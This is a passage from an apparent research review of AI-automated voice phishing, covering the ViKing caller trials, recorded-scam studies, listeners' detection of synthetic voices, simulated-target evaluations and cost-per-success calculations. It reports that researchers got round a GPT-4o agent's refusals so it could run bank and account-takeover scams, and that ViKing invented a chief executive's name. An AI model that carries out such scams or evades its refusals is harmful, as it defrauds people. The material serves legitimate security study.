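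Other faults come from the model's text. ViKing once introduced itself with the name of the person it was calling, and another time asked for the participant's own number instead of the chief executive's. When a participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call. The profile gave the model only the participant's name, so a fuller one might prevent this kind of invention. Long replies were a more common problem. In about half of the calls, the average reply lasted over 15 seconds, even though the model had been told to keep replies short.

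At DEF CON, Wintermeyer heard one bot insult the person it had called and others ask the same question repeatedly. He does not give the wording or the cause. The language model must have written the insult, unless the synthesiser mispronounced something harmless, but the model may have been responding to a badly garbled transcript. The repeated questions have even more possible causes, and finding the right one would require comparing the recording, the transcript and the model's replies.

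### How a person can listen in and stop a call

ViKing could end a call automatically in two ways, with the model's marker or at the ten-minute limit. Neither helps if the model starts insulting someone in the first minute, so a person has to be listening live to end the call.

The commercial calling platform that DirectDefense used had no built-in way to listen to outgoing calls in progress, so the team ran each call through a conference line. The operators could listen and intervene if necessary, and the audience heard the call over loudspeakers. A conference system handles each participant's connection separately, so an operator can mute or disconnect the bot and leave the other person on the line, or end the call for everyone. The contest rules allowed operators to manage their bots from a soundproof booth but not to speak during a call, because the result would then partly measure the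 operator's skill.

Listening to the call is safer than reading a live transcript, which may include sentences the employee never heard or miss a word that changes the meaning. Even an attentive operator may need two seconds to recognise a forbidden question and press a button. That is often too late to stop the question, but there may still be time to end the call before the employee answers.

Having an operator listen live also limits the number of calls. ViKing can run several at once, each from its own telephone number, but a person can properly follow only one. An organisation that wants an operator on every call therefore needs about as many people as it would if people made the calls.

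## How many people comply with an automated caller, and whether they can tell

Recorded messages could get secrets out of people before automated callers could hold a conversation. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) dialled the work numbers of 3,000 staff at Arizona State University during one week in March 2017 and played them recorded scam messages. The university's ethics board had approved the calls, but the recipients had not agreed to take part.

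### Recorded calls to 3,000 employees

Each message described a threat or reward, such as a tax lawsuit or a bonus, and asked the listener to press 1. A second message asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity theft. The software stored only whether the person pressed any key at this point, not which one. It then told them the call was a test and asked whether the scam had convinced them.

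Tu and colleagues divided the phone numbers at random into ten groups of 300. They varied the area code, the name on the display, the organisation the caller claimed to represent and the story. They also varied the voice, which could be synthetic or recorded human, male or female, with an American or an Indian accent. Testing every combination would have taken 384 groups, so they mostly changed one feature at a time from a standard call. In that call, which showed a Washington number, the caller had a synthetic male voice with an American accent, claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and threatened a lawsuit.

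Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) then entered at least one digit. Thirty-seven of those 148 said afterwards that they had not believed the call. Tu and colleagues subtracted them and called the remaining 111 (3.7%) "possibly tricked". Some of the 111 may have typed invented digits and hung up before the survey. But the 3.7% is a share of all numbers dialled, and voicemail answered the vast majority of calls, so the share among people who heard the message must have been much higher.

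The rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.3% across the ten groups. The table compares pairs of groups that differed in one respect and shows how many of the 300 people in each group were possibly tricked.

| What changed | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed caller and story | IRS, lawsuit: 6 (2.0%) | University, pay withheld: 21 (7.0%) |
| Area code | Washington: 2 (0.7%) | Toll-free: 12 (4.0%) |
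| Name on the display | None: 21 (7.0%) | "W-2 Administration": 31 (10.3%) |
| Voice | Synthetic: 2 (0.7%) | Recorded human: 6 (2.0%) |
| Gender of the synthetic voice | Male: 2 (0.7%) | Female: 10 (3.3%) |
| Accent of the human voice | Indian: 3 (1.0%) | American: 6 (2.0%) |

The pretext made the clearest difference. When Tu and colleagues pooled groups, the university pretext tricked 39 people out of 600 and the IRS pretext only three. That thirteenfold gap overstates the pretext's effect, because the pooled groups also had different area codes. In the first row of the table, where both groups saw a local number, the university pretext was three and a half times as successful as the IRS one.

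The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that spoofed caller ID is the key factor. The effect of the toll-free area code remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rise from 7.0% to 10.3% when the display showed a department name could be chance in groups of this size.

The recorded human voice tricked six people and the synthetic voice tricked two, but this difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from half a percentage point in favour of the synthetic voice to about three points in favour of the human one. So few people were tricked that the human voice could have been several times as effective without the study detecting it.

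### Live calls to 240 people playing secretaries

Unlike a recording, ViKing could answer questions. In Figueiredo and colleagues' trial, each of the 240 recruits played a secretary at an invented company and had its details in front of them, some public and some secret. Each recruit took three calls. Two were harmless, one from a courier and one from a prospective business partner. In the other, which could come first, second or last, ViKing tried to get one of three secrets. It posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's direct number, as IT support to get the secretary's username and password, or as the personnel department to get the secretary's Social Security number.

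Each of the four groups had 60 people, 20 for each secret. The researchers told the first group only to act professionally. They told the second group that secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers, and gave the third group examples of such information. The fourth group watched a video that repeated the advice and said attackers had already targeted the company by telephone.

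| Warning | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) | 65% to 86% |
| General rule | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) | 46% to 70% |
| Rule with examples | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27% to 51% |
| Video and past attacks | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23% to 46% |

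Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed the secret. The confidence intervals, again from Wilson's method, are wide. In the most strongly warned group, 20 of 60 people disclosed it, but the true rate for similar people in the same situation could be anywhere from just under a quarter to nearly a half.

Of the 116 who kept the secret, 61 refused outright, and most of the others put the caller off. Longer calls succeeded less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But ViKing hung up once it obtained the secret, which shortened the successful calls.

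The trial had no human callers, but the researchers added a small comparison in the final version of their paper. A professional ethical hacker, someone companies hire to attack them with permission, made the malicious call to 20 new participants. All had received the strongest warning, and the hacker sought the Social Security number. Ten of the 20 disclosed it, compared with eight of 20 for ViKing. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 41 percentage points in the hacker's favour to 21 in ViKing's. The scoring also differed, because the hacker reported his or her own successes, while the researchers scored ViKing by reading the transcripts.

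### What the warnings changed

The fall from 77% to 33% is too large to be due to chance. However, the groups took part one after another, so the warning each person received depended on when they signed up. Differences between the people in each group may explain some of the fall, but are very unlikely to explain most of it.

The examples seem to have mattered mainly for the chief executive's number. Disclosures of it fell from 17 in the second group to 8 in the third, while disclosures of the other two secrets fell only from 18 to 15. People in the second group knew that they should protect confidential information, but without instructions that named a telephone number, most apparently did not think of it as confidential. A company that tells its staff to guard secrets would have the same problem with the harmless-looking product name in the contractor example.

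The video and the mention of past attacks lowered the rate by another five points. The interval for that change runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 12, so the trial doesn't show whether they helped.

The warnings also led some people in the later groups to refuse the prospective partner even public information, such as the company's annual revenue, or to pass the caller on to a colleague. A company would have to weigh such refusals against the attacks the warnings prevent.

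Training at work would probably achieve less than these warnings did. Participants read or watched the warnings minutes before the phone rang, and the later instructions nearly revealed the experiment's purpose, whereas an employee may have taken their last security course eleven months earlier. One remedy is to warn people during the call. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (a 2025 study) tested spoken warnings played just before the scam began, with 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people. Some heard no warning, some a short one and some a warning that described the context of the call. The main result was that users heeded the warnings.

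### What role-play with invented secrets can show

ViKing's trial shows that software could call a stranger and get them to disclose information without human help during the call. The trial is also useful for comparing how different secrets and warnings affect disclosure, because all participants played the same role under nearly the same conditions.

Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the 52% is not an estimate for real offices. Participants had nothing to lose, they were paid £12 an hour to play a helpful secretary, and some may have felt that refusing would spoil the exercise. They also had no colleagues to ask, while a real secretary might well know everyone in the personnel department by voice.

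Other features of the role-play probably made ViKing's task harder. It had only the participant's first name, whereas a real attacker could have spent days reading about the company and its staff. Participants also had reason to expect some deception, and they took three calls from strangers in about 15 minutes. It is not known how far these effects cancel out.

Comparing the 52% with the 3.7% from Arizona also doesn't show how much language models have improved on recordings. The Arizona figure includes thousands of people who didn't answer and concerns people's own personal numbers, whereas everyone in the ViKing trial answered and the secrets were fictitious.

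### A survey of 4,100 people

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave up live conversation to get a much larger sample in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Heiding had also led the email trials with volunteers. Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, which makes one of the voice models they tested.

The study recruited 4,100 people to represent adult internet users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The five scam stories involved a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a donation, the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI models, with human recordings for comparison.

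Overall, 16.5% complied, but Heiding and colleagues counted "unsure" as well as "yes" as compliance, so the share who said "yes" may be much smaller. Participants also judged recordings instead of receiving calls. They had nothing to lose, but they also felt no pressure from a caller waiting for an answer. In ViKing's trial, people had to refuse a caller during a live conversation.

The story made a large difference to compliance, which was highest, at 36.1%, for the sister in distress. Her voice was a clone, an imitation of a particular person that an AI model produces from recordings. If the 37 groups were about equal in size, each had around 111 people, and the 95% interval for the 36.1% rate is about 28% to 45%.

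Heiding and colleagues report that the odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for the sister story as for the MasterCard story. The sister story's compliance rate of 36.1% corresponds to odds of 0.361 ÷ 0.639, or 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard story, which is a rate of just under 10%. The sister story's rate was therefore a little under four times as high, not 5.33 times, assuming that both published figures describe the same listeners. The donation and grandmother stories had roughly three times the odds of the MasterCard story, while the Gmail story's odds were no higher.

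The 36.1% is weak evidence about the effect of voice cloning, because the story and the voice changed together. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6% without imitating anyone's relative. Listeners also can't have recognised the sister's voice, since people across the country heard the same recording and had to imagine the speaker was their sister.

*"You Creep! It Really Worked!"* (2025) used a more realistic setup. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned the voice of one person in each pair and had the clone call the other from what looked like that person's number. They found the cloned voice and familiar number highly persuasive together, particularly for family emergencies. The analysis is based on the 14 participants' accounts, so it explains how such a call feels but gives no compliance rate.

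### Whether listeners could tell

Participants in the survey recognised AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time, but they recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. The higher score for AI voices may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "AI" rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this habit by averaging the success rates for AI and human voices. A listener who always answers "AI" gets 100% of the AI voices right and none of the human ones, and so scores 50%. Someone who ignores the recording and answers "AI" 70% of the time also scores 50%, the average of 70% and 30%. In the survey, balanced accuracy was (70.3 + 24.3) ÷ 2 = 47% with the human recording that listeners recognised least often, and (70.3 + 45.8) ÷ 2 = 58% with the one they recognised most often. At best, they did a little better than guessing,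 so their 70.3% mostly reflects an inclination to answer "AI".

People who used AI often were no better at recognising AI voices than people who never used it. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said the sound of the AI calls had made them suspicious, whereas the same words seemed less artificial in writing. This fits the survey, where listeners heard signs of a machine even in human voices.

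People may be growing more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed 35,532 answers from 1,768 people who played an online game in which about half the clips were fake. Accuracy on real voices was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game, while accuracy on fake voices hardly changed (71.2%, from 72.9%). They conclude that people have become more distrustful of genuine speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

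Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the change, because it would have led players to catch more fakes than before. They caught slightly fewer, so real and fake speech must also have become harder to tell apart. Newer fakes are a likely reason, since players recognised only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The clips of real speech had also changed, and some came from collections published after 2021, so part of the drop may be due to the recordings rather than the players.

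Unlike an employee on the telephone, the players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and they learned the right answer after each one. People who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time, compared with 67% in the first five rounds. An automatic detector scored 94.5% on the same task, although Müller and Choong note that such detectors often fail on systems they were not trained on.

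In other experiments, listeners leaned the opposite way, towards judging voices human. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* (2026) reports on a study from Queen Mary University of London in which people judged 58% of voice clones and 62% of real voices to be human. If the only other answer was "AI", they recognised 42% of the clones. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) used clones of more than 200 speakers and also found that people are poor at detecting them.

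| Listeners | AI voices right | Human voices right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "AI" 70% of the time at random | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Heiding and colleagues, least recognised human voice | 70.3% | 24.3% | 47% |
| Heiding and colleagues, most recognised human voice | 70.3% | 45.8% | 58% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.9% | 72.7% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 64.1% | 68% |
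| London study, reported by Notebookcheck | 42% | 62% | 52% |

### Synthetic voices in scam scripts

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of four invented scam calls, whereas the clips in the online game had nothing to do with fraud. Two AI voices and two American men each delivered their scripts once calmly and once urgently, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 participants could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure".

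Participants gave the right answer 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably worse than guessing. But the researchers scored "unsure" as wrong, then compared the result with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The answers they published for each clip imply that between 38 and 73 of the 352 responses were "unsure". Without those, participants were right between 42% and 47% of the time, much closer to 50%. With only four speakers, one misleading voice could also account for much of the shortfall.

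In a second analysis in the same paper, which does not depend on the 50% mark, Bhatti and colleagues compared how often people answered "AI" to AI clips and to human ones. The rates were almost the same, so the listeners could barely tell the two apart. They leaned slightly towards answering "human", unlike those in the larger survey.

The participants' explanations suggest why. They took hesitations, filler words and emotion as signs of a person, but the researchers had written the same filler words and pauses into the scripts for both kinds of voice. They took a flat delivery as a sign of a machine, so they tended to misjudge human speakers who sounded monotonous. The nine participants, out of 22, who had taken part in a security awareness programme misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

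Whether people seem trusting or suspicious of a voice may depend on how researchers ask. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the suspicious parts of 20 recordings, and counted unmarked speech as judged authentic. Detection of wholly synthetic speech was below chance. But a listener who rightly suspected a ten-second synthetic clip and marked only one odd second was counted as judging the other nine authentic, so the method makes people look more trusting than they may be. The researchers also warned half the listeners that a malicious actor was targeting the platform they were meant to protect, while the others believed they were evaluating a promising new technology. The warning had no overall effect on accuracy.

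This is consistent with the result of the warnings in the ViKing trial, because those warnings were about the information, and people could follow them without forming an opinion about the voice.

### Why persuasiveness mattered more than sounding human

Figueiredo and colleagues also examined whether people noticed that the caller was software. In the introduction to their 2024 paper, they write that 68.33% of participants perceived the calls as realistic. In the results section, however, that figure is the share who rated the caller's credibility and trustworthiness as neutral or better; only 46.25% rated it above neutral. On the closest question about realism, 62.92% found the calls comparable to, or better than, ordinary telephone conversations with people.

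Although the software was realistic, 197 of the 240 participants (82%) said after learning the truth that they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Only 43 did not report an early suspicion, but 124 people disclosed the secret, so at least 81 of those who disclosed it also reported suspecting an AI early. Hindsight may have inflated these reports, and some people may have become suspicious during a different call from the one in which they gave the secret away. Even so, many people evidently helped the caller despite suspecting it was a machine.

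In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, listeners' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice sounded. This held whether they thought the caller was an AI or a person. The result is partly built into the questions, because someone willing to do what a caller asks will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. Most of the AI voices also scored high for sounding human, so those scores varied too little to explain much of the difference between those who comply and those who refuse.

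The behaviour of people who received calls supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. In Arizona, the pretext had a clear effect, but using a synthetic rather than a human voice did not. In ViKing's trial, participants who found the caller credible were considerably more likely to have disclosed the secret, but disclosure was only weakly correlated with how realistic they found the voice (about 0.2). They gave these ratings after the calls, when those who had disclosed something had a reason to remember the caller as credible.

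A likely explanation is that an artificial voice is no longer a clear sign of fraud. Some participants in the study by Bhatti and colleagues assumed that banks commonly use automated callers, so they thought a synthetic voice could belong to a real bank. Telling people that a voice is AI may not help much. *Digital Lyrebirds* found that voice clones increased trust, and found no evidence that disclosure weakened this effect.

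Software may also now be more persuasive than most human callers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was better than debate champions at changing minds and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

The employee in the contractor example therefore gains little from working out whether the technician is a person, since a human caller may be lying and an automated one may really be calling for the contractor. Notebookcheck cites German police advice to hang up and call back on a known number, which works equally well against human and automated impostors.

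## Tests in which the target is simulated

The trials described so far needed human targets, or at least people willing to listen to a recording. A laboratory that wants to test every new model can't easily recruit hundreds of volunteers each time, so it can replace the target with a second language model or a researcher playing the part. A person or another model then judges whether the attack worked. Such a test is quick and cheap to repeat, but if both sides are models, the result only shows how one model responds to another.

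### One run, from an invented employee to a score

To test whether a model could get the employee in the contractor example to reveal the name of the remote-access software by chat instead of by telephone, a laboratory first needs an employee for the model to target. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent each target's occupation, interests, location and cultural background.

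The attacker's instructions give it a false role and name the information it should obtain, while the target's instructions describe a character and leave out the attacker's goal. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, by Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), both sides' replies depend on the conversation so far. The attacker's replies also depend on its goal, and the target's on a description of the target's personality. If the researchers remove the harmful intent but keep the role, the same program produces harmless conversations, such as one with a recruiter who is only recruiting. They generated 450 of these alongside 900 attacks, which let them check whether detection software raises false alarms.

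A program passes the messages back and forth until the conversation meets a stopping rule. Kumarage and colleagues ran every conversation for ten turns. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, also set a limit of ten turns but stopped earlier if the attacker succeeded, the target recognised the scam or the conversation broke down. The judge then scores the transcript.

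### What counts as success

Scoring rules differ so much that two tests of "persuasion" may have little in common. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) lists scores based on a judge model's opinion, the target's self-reported beliefs, and fixed criteria, such as whether a payment took place.

Wan and colleagues ran 250 conversations for each of five models and had a judge model grade the attacker's skill from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (excellent). They used versions of Llama 3 without safety training so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Four people also graded ten conversations per model, giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Meta concluded that Llama 3 could help to scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available. That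 conclusion depends only on how the models rank, and a simulation can support a ranking better than an estimate of how many people would comply. All five models are long out of date.

Other tests measure success by what the target does. In one test reported in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, called the mark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, a public version of this test, records how often the mark pays anything and how much it pays in total. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a malicious site. They point out that earlier simulators looked only at requests for personal information within the conversation. This distinction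 is similar to the one between a click and a stolen password in the email trials.

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) checked the outcome most thoroughly. They gave a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o control of a web browser, and a researcher talked to it as a credulous victim who handed over whatever it asked for. They got round the model's refusals to handle login details, then tested five scams five times each. After each run, they checked on the real website whether the agent had logged in or moved the money.

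The agent succeeded in nine of the 25 runs, or 36% (95% interval 20% to 55%). Success ranged from three runs out of five for taking over an email account to one out of five for a bank transfer, but five runs per scam are too few to show that one scam was harder than another. The successful bank transfer took 26 browser actions in about three minutes, and the agent had to retry several of them. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, a problem ViKing also had.

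This 36% measures something quite different from the 52% of participants who disclosed a secret to ViKing. The researcher playing the victim always gave in, so the software caused every failure. ViKing had to persuade people but did nothing with the passwords it obtained. A complete attack would have to persuade the victim and then use the password, and neither study tested the two together.

### How trusting the simulated target is

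The target's instructions strongly affect the result. *Make Me Pay* has a "guarded" version, in which the instructions warn the target that the other side will try to deceive it and forbid it to give money away for any reason. In the "generous" version, the instructions say that the target wants to give its money away as soon as possible. A payment rate therefore means little unless the report states which version was used.

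Yuan and colleagues ran the largest of these simulations, with 18,648 conversations in Chinese and English, and found that few attacks succeeded. Each of eight models played both attacker and target against every model, including itself, in ten kinds of fraud that China's Ministry of Public Security has described.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reached the goal | 4.1% | 5.4% |
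| Target recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| Conversation broke down (the remainder) | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The models' safety rules caused most of the breakdowns, usually within the first three turns, so the breakdowns are weak evidence about persuasion. Excluding the breakdowns, the success rates are 5.7% and 6.8%. The researchers had also excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which from the first turn refused to play the scammer.

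Even the corrected rates probably reflect the setup more than how real people behave. The instructions presented the target as an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation, a hint that real victims don't get. For safety, the attackers also had to write placeholders instead of real links, account numbers and codes, which may have made their messages look odd. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates of how well scams work in the real world.

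Simulated people tend to be too agreeable when nothing in their instructions suggests danger. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users were predictable, cooperative and unusually well organised. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated respondents expressed much less distrust of the health care system than real ones on some survey questions.

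None of these three papers involved an attack, and a model that readily trusts a hospital may still recognise a familiar scam from its training data. Whether simulated targets are more trusting or more suspicious than people therefore depends on the instructions, the model and how closely the attack resembles a known fraud.

Simulated targets also vary too little. The simulated respondents in the health care survey clustered around the middle of the scale, while real answers were more spread out. This matters because an attacker may need only one careless employee. If 5% of a company's staff would give the caller the product name, a simulation that makes every employee moderately careful could estimate the risk as zero.

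Giving simulated targets different personalities makes them more varied, but not necessarily more realistic. Kumarage and colleagues gave their targets high or low levels of five standard personality traits and found that attacks often succeeded fully against highly agreeable ones. That may only show that the model can act out the word "agreeable". They also found that highly conscientious targets were more vulnerable, and they cite research on rule-following in support. But earlier in the paper, they cite research linking vulnerability to low conscientiousness. Because published research supports both results, agreement with it is weak evidence that the simulated targets are realistic.

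Some studies test AI assistants themselves, not as stand-ins for employees, so their success rates do not measure how often people comply. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had an attacker model try to trick assistants that can make payments for their users. The attacks succeeded in 17% to 84% of the Chinese tasks, depending on the assistant.

### Whether judge models agree with people

Wan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between their judge model's scores and the human grades. That is high, but the sample was small. The 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.94 if they calculated the correlation from all 50 graded conversations separately, and from about 0.04 to 0.99 if they used one average for each of the five models. The paper's wording allows either. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, since a judge that gave every attacker one point too many could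 still have a correlation of 1 with the human grades.

Studies that sort conversations into categories usually report kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Two raters who agree on 85% of cases when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kumarage and colleagues had two people and a model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the 900 attacks as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful. They report a kappa of 0.796 for the three together and conclude that a model can provide reliable labels. However, the joint figure doesn't show whether the model agreed with the people as closely as they agreed with each other. It would be about the same if the two people agreed with each other at 0.90 and the model agreed with each of them at only 0.75.

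*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between people and between models separately, though for labelling tactics in Chinese scam calls rather than judging success. Two people who labelled 118 calls reached a kappa of 0.69, and two models reached 0.97. The kappa for all four raters was 0.66, which implies that a model and a person typically agreed at a little under 0.6. The models therefore agreed closely with each other, but they agreed with people less than the two people agreed with each other. Adding a second judge model may do little to reveal the first one's mistakes.

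Yuan and colleagues relied less on models to judge success. The attacker reported at the end of each conversation whether it had succeeded, but two trained people checked every conversation and overruled the report when the transcript contradicted it.

Even a reliable judge can't show how real people would respond if the simulated target is unrealistic. Human graders can confirm that a simulated employee gave away the product name, but not that a real employee would have done so. The two problems may overlap in Meta's test, where, according to Wan and colleagues, a judge model also played the victim. If a single model did both jobs, it may have given high ratings to the kind of argument it tends to accept.

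In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated 571 rounds of voice phishing, and police experts' assessments supported the realism of the procedure. The experts know how such calls unfold, but they can't infer from that what share of the people called would comply.

### Comparing simulated and human targets

None of these studies tested the same attack on people, so there is no simulated figure to compare with, for example, the 54% click-through rate that Heiding and colleagues measured for their agent's emails. Yuan and colleagues leave the comparison with human responses to future work.

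In research on ordinary persuasion, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed during a conversation and scored simulated targets on how closely they followed the human pattern. Models with only ordinary instructions scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A target that used an explicit probability model to update its beliefs scored 81, so better simulations are possible, at least for opinions. The study did not test whether people would give up a password, which is a different kind of decision.

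Simulating particular individuals is harder still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built models of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared each model with the person it was based on across 19 studies. The average correlation was only 0.20, and the personal information made the models only slightly more accurate than one generic model. A company that used such models to predict which employees would fall for a contractor's test call could easily train the wrong people.

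*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) shows how to compare simulated and human targets directly. In its first experiment, the persuaders had to win over a program that chose rationally among several proposals. A later experiment replaced the program with people, who saw the same partial information. These people were still partly playing a role, because the researchers assigned their preferences and dropped anyone whose first choice did not fit them.

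The ViKing trial could be repeated with a simulated target in the same way. Researchers could give a model the secretary's instructions, the company details and each of the four warnings in turn, then have ViKing call it. If the disclosure rate fell from about 77% to 33% across the warnings, as it did among people, that would be good evidence that the simulation is realistic. If only the average rate matched, the evidence would be much weaker, because the researchers could have adjusted the instructions to produce that match.

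Without such checks, using simulated targets to improve attacks or defences is risky. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) repeatedly adapts phishing strategies against victims simulated by a model, with different levels of awareness. A strategy that succeeds against them may exploit model behaviour that people do not share, in which case training based on it would prepare staff for the wrong attack.

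### People and a role-playing agent in social games

In a game, a real person can be the target without exposing any real secrets. Daza, Irigoyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction*, had 15 volunteers play two games against an agent built on GPT-5.4, which played a calculating, self-interested partner. The volunteers knew the researchers were recording their faces, eye movements and heart rates.

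In the first game, the two sides exchanged three rounds of messages about a shortage of oxygen, then each chose to share or steal. They got two points each if both shared and nothing if both stole. If only one side stole, it got three points and the other got one. The winner then had the advantage in a second game, where one side proposed how to divide a resource and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

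About 91% of the participants shared, while the agent stole in 27% of the games and never lost. These published percentages are multiples of one-eleventh, so they seem to be based on 11 people rather than 15. If so, ten people shared, and the agent stole from two of them. In the second game, participants rejected every 90–10 offer that favoured the agent and accepted all but one of the 60–40 offers.

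The high rate of sharing is weak evidence of misplaced trust. Daza and colleagues call the first game an adapted Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, stealing scores more whatever the other side does, but here someone who expected the agent to steal did better by sharing, which earned one point instead of none. Two of the three ready-made replies in each round of messages were also cooperative, which may have encouraged people to share.

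Three of the 11 players (27%, 95% interval 10% to 57%) thought they were playing against a human. The players had little evidence to judge by, because the researchers had scripted every message and branch of the conversation in advance. The game therefore did not test improvisation, which distinguishes ViKing from a recording. Daza and colleagues treat the results as exploratory and are collecting more sessions, including games between two people and between two agents. These games would let them check whether simulated players share and steal as often as real ones under the same rules.

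## What an automated attack costs and when it would pay

A success rate alone does not tell an attacker whether a call is worth making. A caller that gets the product name from only one employee in ten may still be a bargain at 40 cents a call, while a persuasive one may lose money if every call ties up a well-paid person. Two formulas turn the rates from the trials into money:

- cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate
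- profit per hour = (attempts per hour × success rate × average gain) − running cost per hour

Researchers can measure every term in the cost formula. The profit formula also includes the criminal's average gain, which they have to guess because they can't ethically steal from participants.

### The cost of one success

Figueiredo and colleagues added up the telephone, speech and language-model fees for ViKing's 240 malicious calls and got an average of 38.5 cents per call. Dividing by 77%, the disclosure rate without a warning, gives $0.50 per secret. Dividing by 33%, the rate after the strongest warning, gives $1.16. (The paper's conclusion has a range of $0.38 to $1.13, which doesn't fit these rates. A secret would cost 38 cents only if everybody disclosed it.)

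The formula also includes the cost of failed calls. Successful calls were shorter and cost 31 cents on average, compared with about 46 cents for failed calls.

The figure of 38.5 cents per call is probably a little too high. It includes 4.9 cents for the text the language model wrote, which averaged 282 tokens (pieces of words) per call. At three cents per thousand tokens, 4.9 cents is instead the price of 1,632 tokens, the number the model read. The paper's averages for all calls and for successful calls show the same pattern, so the researchers seem to have multiplied the price of output by the amount of input. With the right count, a call costs about 34 cents and a secret costs between $0.45 and $1.03. OpenAI's charge for the experiment's 720 calls was also lower than the published averages imply, at about $33 rather than $84.

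For the email trial, Heiding and colleagues estimate a cost per email of four cents for the language models and one cent for the sender's web domain. An attacker has to replace the domain after about 100 emails because spam filters start to block it.

| Attempt | Cost | Success rate | What counts as success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing, no warning | 38.5¢ | 77% | Secret disclosed | $0.50 |
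| ViKing, general rule | 38.5¢ | 58% | Secret disclosed | $0.66 |
| ViKing, rule with examples | 38.5¢ | 38% | Secret disclosed | $1.00 |
| ViKing, video and past attacks | 38.5¢ | 33% | Secret disclosed | $1.16 |
| Text agent, 101 volunteers | 5¢ | 54% | Link clicked | $0.09 |
| Same cost, German university's rate | 5¢ | 10% | Link clicked | $0.50 |

A click at nine cents is not necessarily a better buy than a password at a dollar, since most clicks lead to nothing.

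Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that warnings might deter attackers by more than doubling the cost of each success. But the increase is only 66 cents, which seems unlikely to deter an attacker who gains hundreds of dollars from each success. Warnings would matter more to an attacker whose profit was already small.

### From clicks to profit

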